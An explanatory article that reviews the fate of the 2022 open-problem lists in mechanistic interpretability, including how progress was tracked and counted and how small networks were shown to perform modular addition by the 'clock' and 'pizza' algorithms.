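# What became of the 2022 open problems in mechanistic interpretability

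## What did the 2022 lists ask for?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. A network consists of large matrices whose entries a training procedure has adjusted in many small steps until the outputs were mostly right. Nobody wrote down the method those matrices carry out, so researchers try to recover it, somewhat as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, for concrete scientific and engineering ends.

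In 2022 the field was young and small, and two publications late that year listed its open questions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, published *Toy Models of Superposition* on 14 September. The paper studied very small networks that store more information than they seem to have room for, and closed with a set of open questions. On 28 December Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked on interpretability at Anthropic, began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of blog posts listing problems that newcomers could take up. Below, "the 2022 list" means Nanda's sequence.

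### One sentence through a language model

A single example can introduce nearly all the vocabulary a reader needs for either publication. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a competent language model continues with "Mary". Suppose the model is GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers studied in much of the early work.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The name "Claire" is one token with a space before it and two tokens, "Cl" and "aire", without the space. For each token, the model looks up a list of 768 numbers and adds another list that encodes the token's position. This sum starts a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Each of the model's twelve layers reads the running total at every position and adds the result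 of its computation back in. At the end, the model converts the total at the last token, "to", into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The model gets the sentence right when the logit of "Mary" is higher than the logit of "John". The gap between them, the logit difference, is a common measure of how clearly the model favors the right name.

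Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains twelve attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. To compute its output at "to", a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, reads the residual stream at each position in proportion to its weight, and adds a transformed copy to the residual stream at "to". A head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" and copies the name across supplies much of what the model needs to complete the sentence. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a function that flattens negative values to roughly zero, and compresses the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is called a neuron. One neuron might fire on first names, for instance, including "Mary" and "John". MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters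 in such a model, and in 2022 researchers understood them much less well than they did attention heads.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is a first name" or "this name has occurred before". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning that a particular weighted sum of the numbers at some point in the network measures how strongly the feature is present.

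A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, had published a circuit for this task shortly before Nanda's list appeared, calling the task indirect object identification (IOI). Roughly, some heads in GPT-2 Small detect that "John" has occurred twice, other heads carry that information to the position of "to" and steer attention away from the repeated name, and later heads copy the remaining name.

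Such an explanation needs evidence that the components do what it claims. One kind of evidence comes from ablation, in which a researcher removes a component and observes how the output changes. Removing a head can mean setting its output to zero, or replacing it with its average over many texts or its output on a random other text, and the choice can change the result. If removing a name-copying head makes the logit difference collapse, the head mattered. A head can also matter when removing it causes only a small drop, because GPT-2 Small has backup heads that start copying the name when the usual ones are removed.

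Activation patching is more specific. The researcher prepares a second text that differs in one respect, "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", whose right answer is "John". The two texts line up token for token. The researcher runs the second text, saves one head's output at "to", then runs the first text again with the saved output in place of the head's own. Write *d* for the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". The share of the behaviour that the swap carries over is

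(*d* on the first text − *d* after patching) ÷ (*d* on the first text − *d* on the second text).

A value of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it flipped the answer completely. If *d* is 3 on the first text and −3 on the second, and patching one head brings it to 0, that head accounts for half of the difference. Nanda suggests in item 6.5 of his list that patching should fail when the output depends on two variables and the researcher changes only one.

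### Neurons that answer to several things

Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron stood for one feature, because we could then list what a network represents by listing its neurons. Some neurons do, particularly in image models, where people have found neurons for curves and for dogs' snouts. Elhage and colleagues report that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features, such as first names and closing brackets, is called polysemantic.

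Their explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with 3,072 neurons can hold only 3,072 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Because the angles aren't exact, features interfere, so when one is present, some of the others look faintly present too. For example, five features can share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. A feature present at strength 1 then shows up at strength 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours. A neuron-like cut-off that sets small readings to zero can remove most of this interference. Superposition works well when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. If two unrelated features each occur on one token in a hundred, they occur together on about one in ten thousand, so the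 network rarely has to handle both at once.

People observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about why they exist. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three alternatives. The easiest to picture needs only two features and two neurons. If the feature directions are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has a dimension for each feature. Features represented non-linearly would also produce polysemantic neurons, as would a network that composes its representations without discrete features. A count of polysemantic neurons, which several items on the 2022 list call for, is therefore at best indirect evidence about superposition.

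Elhage and colleagues also found the word "feature" hard to define. They considered three working definitions and wrote with one in mind, without committing to it. On that definition, a feature is roughly a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. The difficulty doesn't arise in their toy networks, because they made up the input features themselves and could check which ones the network kept. This let them demonstrate superposition outright in those networks, but they considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to real ones.

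### A list of 200 problems with 339 rows

Nanda wrote mainly for people new to the field who did not know where to start. He published an introduction, a guide to basic skills, and nine posts, one for each category of problem. In each of the nine, he explains why he thinks the area matters, gives practical advice, and lists the problems. He starred the problems that excited him and graded all of them for difficulty from A to D, though he called the grades very rough and subjective. A problems are good for beginners, and he guessed that each would take someone with the basic skills a few days to two weeks. B problems are approachable for beginners but likely to take at least several weeks. C problems are harder or vaguer, up to the size of a two- or three-month internship. D problems are ambitious ideas that still need substantial work to become projects.

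Jay Bailey, a reader of the sequence, then put the problems into a public spreadsheet. In *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, he wrote that he wanted people to be able to sort the problems by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. A copy on Coda, an online document service, is titled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Sharkey and colleagues later gave their unrelated review the same title. Here, "the tracker" means both the spreadsheet and its Coda copy. The Coda copy has 339 rows, which break down as follows by category and by the tracker's grade.

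| Category | Rows | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Toy language models | 23 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| 3. Algorithmic problems | 33 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 4. Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| 5. Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 |
| 6. Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 |
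| 7. Image models | 18 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 8. Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 9. Learned features in language models | 63 | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 339 | 64 | 169 | 91 | 15 |

The list was meant for newcomers, and more than two thirds of its rows are rated A or B. The easy problems are most concentrated in category 9, where many involve searching Neuroscope, a website Nanda had built that shows the texts on which each neuron of several language models fires most strongly. He wanted people to look for neurons that, for example, respond to LaTeX commands or distinguish the Dutch word "die" from the German one. Category 1 concerns language models of one to four layers, small enough that a person might hope to understand a whole neuron from its weights. Category 2 covers models that people had trained for use on real text. Its questions include how GPT-2 continues "Monday,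 Tuesday" and how a code model closes its brackets, and eleven of its rows extend the IOI work.

Category 6 is about the field's tools. Some of its problems are to find cases where ablation or activation patching misleads. Others are to build software that automatically detects known types of attention head, or that compares two models as a programmer would "diff" two files. The tracker lists no A problems for image models or reinforcement learning (training by reward, as in game-playing agents). In the reinforcement learning category, even training a model small enough to study can be a project in itself, and Nanda gives this warning about his idea of training a one- or two-layer chatbot on human preferences.

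The rows vary in scope. Three of them, 1.19 to 1.21, cover three faults of the same small circuit and could have been one row. Six are choose-your-own-adventure prompts, which have no end point. Row 9.62 is a request to contribute a feature to Neuroscope, and 6.48 is a request to fix open issues in TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for looking inside models. Any percentage of "the list" therefore depends a good deal on how one counts the total.

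The tracker also differs in small ways from the posts, whose titles begin *200 COP in MI* (for "concrete open problems"). Coda drops final zeros, so 3.10 appears as a second 3.1. One fine-tuning problem in the post on training dynamics has no number. The tracker numbers it 5.18, so the post's later numbers are each one lower than the tracker's. The last problem in that post is graded C–D, but the tracker lists it as an A. Item numbers here are the tracker's.

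### Three items and what would answer them

Item 3.1, grade A, is "Sorting fixed-length lists". Its format is a start marker, the numbers 4 6 2 9, a middle marker, and then 2 4 6 9. The solver trains a tiny transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2) to produce the sorted half, then works out how the network sorts. The correct output is known for every input, and the network does nothing else, which removes most of what makes language models hard to interpret.

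A good answer would be an algorithm that the solver can state in a few lines and locate in the weights. For example, the solver might conclude that, when producing each number, an attention head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one written. If the sorted list runs 2, 4, 6, the network should then write 6 after 4, and patching in the activations that represent "the last number was 2" should make it write 4 instead. This rule would skip the second 5 in a list with two of them, so a complete answer also has to explain how the network handles repeats. Ideally, the solver would find the same algorithm in networks trained from other random starting points, or explain the alternatives.

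In item 4.31, grade B, the solver starts from a feature that a polysemantic neuron in a one-layer language model responds to. The solver is then to "try to identify every neuron that represents that feature" and say whether the representation is "sparse or diffuse". If the feature were first names, the answer would be a list of neurons, perhaps three or perhaps eight hundred, and some reason to believe the list is complete.

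Part of a method appeared within months. *Probing* means training a simple classifier on a network's activations to see whether it can detect some property of the input, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a version, sparse probing, in which the classifier may use at most *k* neurons. If one neuron detects first names nearly as well as a thousand do, the feature is sparse. If accuracy keeps climbing as *k* grows, it looks diffuse. This is a partial answer, but it falls short of "every neuron" in two respects. First, when two neurons carry the same information, a classifier with a small *k* needs only one and leaves out the other. Second, a probe detects information in the activations whether or not the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it would require ablation, which is easier in a one-layer model because the neurons add directly to the logits and no later layer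 can compensate. The uncertainty about what a feature is also causes a problem here that it does not cause for sorting, because someone has to decide whether "Paris" counts as a first name before anyone can say which neurons represent first names.

Item 5.32, grade D, is to find evidence for or against the hypothesis that scaling laws are smooth because there are "a ton of tiny phase changes which average out to a smooth curve". Scaling laws describe how a language model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. A phase change here is a capability that appears abruptly during training. The one good precedent was induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. They form suddenly, and in small models this makes a visible bump in the training curve. In *200 COP in MI* Nanda predicted that most circuits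 form this way, each contributing too little to show up in the total.

It is much less clear what would settle whether circuits that form abruptly account for the error curve. Finding a few more of them would be encouraging but not enough. To support the claim, a study would have to break a real model's error into many separate pieces, find that most of them drop abruptly, and show that their sizes and timing add up to the measured curve. Finding that typical pieces improve gradually even under close inspection would be evidence against it.

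The choice of measure can make learning look sudden or gradual. Suppose a model is learning five-digit sums, and its chance of getting any one digit right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. Its chance of getting all five right rises from about 0.03 to 0.59, which can look like a sudden jump on a graph. Nanda advises plotting both smooth and all-or-nothing measures, and warns that a logarithmic time axis also makes changes look more sudden. Michaud, Liu and colleagues later gave the idea a testable form in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, in which networks learn skills in order of how often they are useful.

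The questions at the end of *Toy Models of Superposition* are more like 5.32 than like sorting lists. They have no grades or time estimates and were meant for other researchers. One is whether some statistical test could detect superposition in a network whose true features nobody knows, and another is how realistic the toy networks are. The two lists overlap on purpose. Much of category 4 consists of variations on the toy networks, such as changing the activation function or making some features rarer than others, and item 4.45 is an instruction to pick a problem from the end of the paper.

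### Four labels for what happened next

An item counts as *solved* when someone has answered it at the level of detail it required and supported the answer with a causal test or a proof. Ablation and activation patching are causal tests, but a probe alone is not. For a D problem, it can be hard to say what level of detail the item required.

*Partly solved* means that an answer exists for some models, inputs or components and that we can say what remains. For example, the problem of explaining a sorting network would be partly solved if we could explain how it sorts lists without repeats but not how it sorts lists with them.

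*Superseded* items may still be unanswered, but people no longer pursue them as posed because the field now frames the question differently. Nanda prompted this label in July 2024, when he added a note to his introduction calling the sequence fairly out of date. As an example, he said that it never discusses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers who can look for features among these directions have less reason to start from a polysemantic neuron, as item 4.31 does.

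An item is *untouched* if no published work turns up on the question as written or on one recognisably derived from it. This is the least certain of the four labels, because people sometimes solve small problems without writing them up. An item is *logged* if it has an entry in the tracker's column for existing work, which means only that somebody produced a post, paper or other document about it.

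## How many problems were solved, and by whose count?

One public figure for the whole 2022 list is that 14% of the problems had been solved as of 1 January 2025. It comes from Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved* (2023), a market where people bet play money on the outcome. The market's creator counted the items logged in the tracker and divided by 200. The figure is misleading because the tracker has 339 rows, and a logged item need not be a solved problem.

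### A bet on the tracker

When the market opened on 20 July 2023, 12 problems had an entry in the tracker's column for existing work. Under the rules, the market would settle at the fraction of all problems with existing work dated before 1 January 2025, and anyone who bought at a lower percentage would profit. The most successful trader made only 24 units of play money.

On the closing day, the creator found 29 logged problems, 28 in the Google Sheet and one only in the Coda copy. That is 14.5% of 200, which the creator rounded down to 14%, partly because the 28 in the sheet are exactly 14%.

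The 200 in Nanda's title is a round number, while the 29 are rows in a table of 339, or 8.6% of the rows. Counting each cluster of similar rows as one problem could justify the 200, but any logged rows in the same cluster would then have to be merged too, which would reduce the 29.

It is also unclear which problem the 29th was. The creator gave its number as 6.2, which in the Coda copy could also mean 6.20. Item 6.2 is to find cases where direct logit attribution fails. This technique measures how much each component's output raises the logit of a given token. Item 6.20 is to detect induction heads automatically.

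Logging seems to have slowed. Volunteers logged 12 items in the seven months after Nanda's first post, then 17 in the next seventeen months.

### Which rows people filled in

Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* has one column for existing work and one for people who are working on a problem or would like to. Volunteers propose entries in comments, and Bailey approves them. His instructions don't require anyone to check whether the work answers the question, and the sheet has no column for recording that.

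A volunteer called Kunvar made the Coda copy, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which adds filters and a column for people who want collaborators. The two copies have since diverged. In July 2023, for instance, one person signed up for item 2.20 only in the Coda copy, and another signed up for item 2.4 only in the sheet.

The tally below covers the sheet's first 98 rows, items 1.1 to 4.4, which include all of the first three categories and four of the 45 rows on superposition. A plain-text copy of the sheet drops empty cells, so in two rows we can't tell which column an entry belongs to. Row 3.21 has a volunteer's name and a link to code, and row 3.3 has a name and a date. The table counts both as unclear.

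| Category | Rows | Logged | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Circuits in real language models | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| 3. Algorithmic problems | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| 4. Superposition (first four rows) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 98 | 18 | 2 |

Between 18% and 20% of the first 98 rows are logged, more than twice the rate for the whole list. If nobody logged anything in them after the market closed, then 8 to 10 of the sheet's 28 logged items were among the other 241 rows, a rate of 3% to 4%. These 241 rows include nearly all the superposition problems and everything on training, tools, image models, game-playing agents and individual neurons.

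Traders in a companion Manifold market, *In 2025, category distribution for solved problems from the 200 Concrete Open*, expected a different pattern. They predicted that 14% of the solved problems would come from toy language models, where nobody has logged anything. They gave algorithmic problems 17%, but those make up 10 to 12 of the sheet's 28 logged items, or around 40%, again assuming that none of them came after the close.

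The tally by difficulty uses the sheet's grades, which keep Nanda's ranges, such as B–C. The Coda copy reduces each range to a single letter.

| Grade | Rows | Logged | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 46 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A range of grades | 19 | 1 | 0 |

People logged work on 7 to 9 of the 13 rows that Nanda graded a plain A and on 11 of the other 85. The contrast is weaker with Coda's grades, which give an A to five rows that Nanda graded A–B or A–C. Nobody logged work on those five, so the counts become 7 to 9 of 18 and 11 of 80.

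Difficulty and subject both seem to matter, but their effects are hard to separate fully because 9 of the 13 plain A problems are algorithmic. Among algorithmic problems, people logged work on 4 to 6 of the 9 A problems and 6 of the 24 others. Among problems on circuits in real language models, they logged work on 2 of the 3 A problems and 4 of the 35 others. Among B problems, they logged work on 5 of 11 algorithmic problems, 2 of 17 circuit problems and none of the 16 on toy language models. These numbers are small, so two or three missing entries would change some of the fractions a lot.

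### Entries that overstate the progress

Item 2.37 is about how addition works in large pretrained models. Nanda suggested studying two-digit sums in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), which got about 15% and 50% of such sums right, and he thought smaller models wouldn't be suitable. The work logged there is an explanation of a small transformer trained only to add, along with two posts about a toy model that subtracts. This work might suggest hypotheses about GPT-J, but it doesn't show how GPT-J adds. The same explanation of addition is also logged under item 3.8, five-digit addition and subtraction, where it fits.

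In row 3.3 of the sheet, a note dated 10 July 2023 has replaced the problem statement. The Coda copy still has the original problem, which is to interpret a small network trained to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The note links to a notebook on finding the largest number in a list and to an attempt to formalise that work in Coq, a program for checking proofs. Somebody probably pasted it into the wrong cell, since a shorter version appears beside item 3.5, on taking the minimum or maximum of two numbers. A reader who sorts the sheet to find open problems will not learn that 3.3 was about modular addition.

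Volunteers were often candid about how little they were claiming. In five of the 18 clearly logged rows, their own words or the title of the linked work fall short of an answer:

- 2.2, continuing common sequences: a post and a paper described as related work, and a hackathon project described as preliminary.
- 2.12, choosing pronouns: a hackathon project whose title promises a "preliminary circuit".
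- 3.4, modular subtraction: something its contributor believes is "a partial solution". The link points to a folder in a personal Dropbox account, apparently a university course project, which other people may not be able to open.
- 3.11, training one model on several algorithmic tasks: a paper that "may tackle the problem".
- 3.31, finding the circuits by which a network trained on the board game Othello tracks the board and chooses moves: a post about interfaces inside networks in general, which the volunteer labelled "Conceptually".

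These rows count the same as any other in the market's 29. Under the definitions used here, they would be partly solved at best, and the linked post alone would not qualify 3.31 even for that. Some of the remaining rows are also weak. The entry for item 3.9, for example, is just the word "Code" with a link, so a reader has to open the code to find out whether anyone explained the network or only trained it.

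### Work that nobody entered

The tracker also misses relevant work, because it depends on somebody leaving a comment. Item 2.23 asks what the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small do outside the IOI task, including the "negative" ones, which make the correct name less likely. The row is blank, although McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained what one of the negative heads does across ordinary text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). Item 2.20, on whether backup behaviour follows a general pattern, is also blank, although Rushing and Nanda studied how models compensate for removed components in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

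Nanda, who wrote the list, is an author of both papers, yet neither reached the tracker. Papers by people who had never heard of the tracker were even less likely to be added. Researchers at companies and universities had little reason to check whether their work matched a row in a spreadsheet for beginners.

The sheet also has little information about unfinished projects. Eight of the 98 rows name a volunteer but list no work. One person signed up for the three-letter acronym problem (2.4) in July 2023 and another for closing brackets in code (2.14) in January 2024, but the sheet doesn't show what either found. Some volunteers surely gave up, and others may have learned what they wanted to and moved on without writing anything. Bailey asked people to date their entries so that others could see how recent their interest was, but he had no way to make them report back.

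The share of problems solved could therefore be higher or lower than 8.6%. Requiring every logged row to pass a causal test would lower the figure. Searching the literature for each blank row would raise it, probably by more in the categories that professional researchers cared about, such as circuits in real language models, than in the beginner exercises.

### The list's author withdraws it

By the time the market settled, Nanda had stopped recommending the list. *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* (Sharkey, 2024), published on 18 July 2024, collected ideas that the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had considered but could not all pursue. Sharkey wrote that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field, but that it was more than a year and a half old and many of its ideas no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier.

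Nanda agreed in the comments that the list was "SO out of date". When another reader suggested putting a notice at the top of each post, he replied that this seemed reasonable, and that he had been procrastinating on an updated version and had nothing else he backed enough to recommend instead. He added his note calling the sequence out of date on 19 July, the day after Sharkey's post. In it he also says that he no longer recommends the sequence as a reliable source of problems worth working on, but hopes that it is still useful "for historical reasons" and that he will find time for a second version one day.

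This is a judgement about which problems are worth a researcher's time, and it is only weak evidence of how many had been solved. But it suggests another explanation for the blank rows. Some problems may have been hard, while others may have been left blank because people with the skills to solve them had turned to something else. We can't tell from the tracker which explanation applies to which row.

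The new list opens with a long section on sparse dictionary methods (sparse autoencoders and their relatives), and each idea appears with its proposer's name. Apollo Research warned that some ideas were vague and that not everyone on the team considered every project a high priority. Several of the ideas are recognisably 2022 problems with a stricter standard of success. Nanda had invited people to pick apart neurons in language models of one to four layers. One proposal on the new list is to understand a tiny language model completely, by writing ordinary Python code for every rule found in its weights, such as common word sequences and induction heads, and then measuring how well the code predicts text compared with the model. Another is to explain IOI again using sparse dictionary methods, and to hold the explanation to high standards of faithfulness to the model and specificity to the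 task. A third is to find and label every feature in AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, which would finish an older attempt to describe a single image network in full.

In 2025 Apollo Research also assembled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey and colleagues that draws on the views of about 30 researchers at 18 organisations. It covers the field's progress and main open problems rather than two-week projects for newcomers.

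Newcomers kept using the old list. In the first 98 rows of Bailey's sheet, five volunteers signed up after Nanda's note. The last did so on 15 May 2025, to study how attention-only models with three or four layers differ from those with two. Three of the five chose problems that already had logged work: permuting lists, five-digit addition, and the effect of uneven sparsity on toy models of superposition. The sheet was meant to prevent such repetition, but a problem with a known answer may be better for someone learning the methods, because they can check their work against it.

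## How completely was modular addition explained?

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number *p*, so with *p* = 12, 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers have explained modular addition in small networks more fully than almost anything else on the 2022 list, and ten of the list's items concern it. Nanda had done the core analysis before the list appeared, working out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. He offered that work to newcomers as an example to imitate, so most of the ten items are variations on a case he considered solved.

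Google's PAIR research group calls modular addition "essentially the fruit fly of grokking". Grokking is a long delay between memorising and generalising. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. Accuracy on unseen examples often jumped long after accuracy on the training examples had become perfect.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reproduced this in a very simple setting in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it reads three tokens: *a*, *b* and an equals sign. They trained it on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, using weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its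 accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. It had never seen the answers to those sums, so by then it must have been computing them.

### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating. It puts the number *a* at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1, the numbers go round the circle once in order. With *k* = 2, each step is twice as long, so they go round twice. For a given frequency, the computation has three steps.

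1. The embedding (the lookup table for tokens) supplies the cosine and sine of the angle for *a*, and the same for *b*.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together and combine the products. Writing *x* and *y* for the two angles, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.
3. The output weights hold the cosine and sine for each candidate answer *c*. Combining them with the results of step 2 gives *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

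With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, the numbers are 72 degrees apart. So *a* = 3 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and *b* = 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809 and a sine of (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These are the coordinates of 144 degrees, the position of 2, which is 3 + 4 modulo 5. The scores are as follows.

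| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from 144° | 144° | 72° | 0° | 72° | 144° |
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

With *p* = 5, the right answer scores far above the others. With *p* = 113, its neighbours on the circle are only 3.2 degrees away, and the best wrong answers score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, a gap of about 0.0015. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers come second. For *k* = 14, they are the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. To get a gap of 10 between the logits, a network would have to multiply this score by about 6,500, and weight decay works against weights that large.

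Adding several frequencies solves the problem. At a distance of 8 from the right answer, frequency 14 gives 0.998 but frequency 35 gives −0.990, so the two nearly cancel. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 away, would score about 2.6. Multiplying the scores by about four would then give a gap of 10.

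### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that almost everything inside the network was periodic. There are 56 distinct frequencies for *p* = 113, because *k* and 113 − *k* describe the same waves. Only six had a non-negligible size in the embedding, and later parts of the network used only the five above. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five, reproduced the matrix that converts neuron activations into logits with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. The cosines and sines of *a* + *b* that step 2 should produce explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along those directions.

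Some of the multiplication happens in the attention heads. A head divides its attention between *a* and *b*, and the share it gives to *a* varies as a wave in the two numbers. The head multiplies that share by the information it copies, which is also a wave, so its output contains products of cosines and sines. Two of the four heads do this, each for a single frequency, while the other two seem to amplify the embedding. The MLP layer has to compute the remaining products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing only waves of one frequency and products of two such waves explained more than 85% of the variance.

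This last result describes the neurons' output but not how they produce it. Each neuron applies ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, and it isn't obvious how that could multiply anything. Later work partly explained this.

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation causally with ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss, the error that training minimises. Removing everything else lowered it by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the rest was apparently noise. Deleting the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. The team repeated the analysis with other random seeds, values of *p*, amounts of data and numbers of layers, and every network that generalised under weight decay used some variant of the algorithm.

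### Progress that the loss curve hides

The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues examine what the network was learning before the jump. Their restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the logits and measures how well the network would then do. Their excluded loss removes only the key frequencies and measures the error on the training sums. Memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones affects them little, but it greatly increases the error of a network that relies on the rotation algorithm.

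These two measures divide training into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together, which indicates that the network is memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400, the ordinary loss curves are flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, so the network is shifting from memorised answers to the algorithm. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removes the memorised answers, the total size of the weights drops sharply, and performance on unseen sums jumps. The general algorithm is therefore mostly in place before test accuracy jumps.

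The one-layer networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure toward simpler solutions), such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. When trained on 60% or more of the sums, the networks generalised straight away instead of grokking.

### Ten variations

Here are the ten items, with the tracker's grades.

| Item | Request | Grade | Outcome |
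|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Interpret an MLP with one hidden layer that does modular addition | A | Solved |
| 3.4 | Interpret a network that does modular subtraction | A | Partly solved |
| 3.11 | Train one model on several understood tasks and compare its circuits with those of single-task models | B | Partly solved |
| 3.23 | Repeat the analysis with GELU, a smoothed ReLU | B | Untouched |
| 3.25 | Compare dimensionality reduction techniques on the task | C | Untouched |
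| 3.26 | See whether such techniques find the important weights and the neurons for each frequency | B | Partly solved |
| 5.3 | Explain why the phases of training separate visibly in a two-dimensional plot | B | Untouched |
| 5.4 | Predict when grokking will happen | C | Partly solved |
| 5.5 | Explain why a network picks its frequencies, and why it sometimes switches | C | Partly solved |
| 5.6 | Add a progress measure to the loss to speed up or stop grokking | B | Untouched |

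The tracker is little help here, since its rows for 3.23, 3.25 and 3.26 are blank.

### Clocks and pizzas

An MLP has no attention heads to do the multiplying, so item 3.3 tested whether the algorithm depends on them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on sums modulo 59, a standard one-layer transformer and one with its attention held constant, which makes it equivalent to a ReLU MLP. The standard transformer added by rotation, as Nanda's had, and Zhong and colleagues named this the clock algorithm. The constant-attention network used a different algorithm, which they called the pizza algorithm.

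A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between *a* and *b*. If the two angles are *x* and *y*, the midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle (*x* + *y*)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos((*x* − *y*)/2)|. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line, and the network only needs to work out which line it is on. The region around each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name. The score for a candidate *c* is

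|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The clock must multiply its inputs, while the pizza only needs an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute by handling the positive and negative cases separately. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether attention passes on the vector sum of the two embeddings, as in a pizza, or the sum of their angles, as in a clock.

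With *p* = 5, three pairs of numbers sum to 2: 1 and 1, 3 and 4, and 0 and 2. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three, but the pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.809 and 0.309 respectively. When two inputs are exactly opposite, such as 1 and 7 on a twelve-hour dial, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no direction to read the answer from. An odd *p* has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Networks reduce these errors by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network's embedding, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the clock network got 100%.

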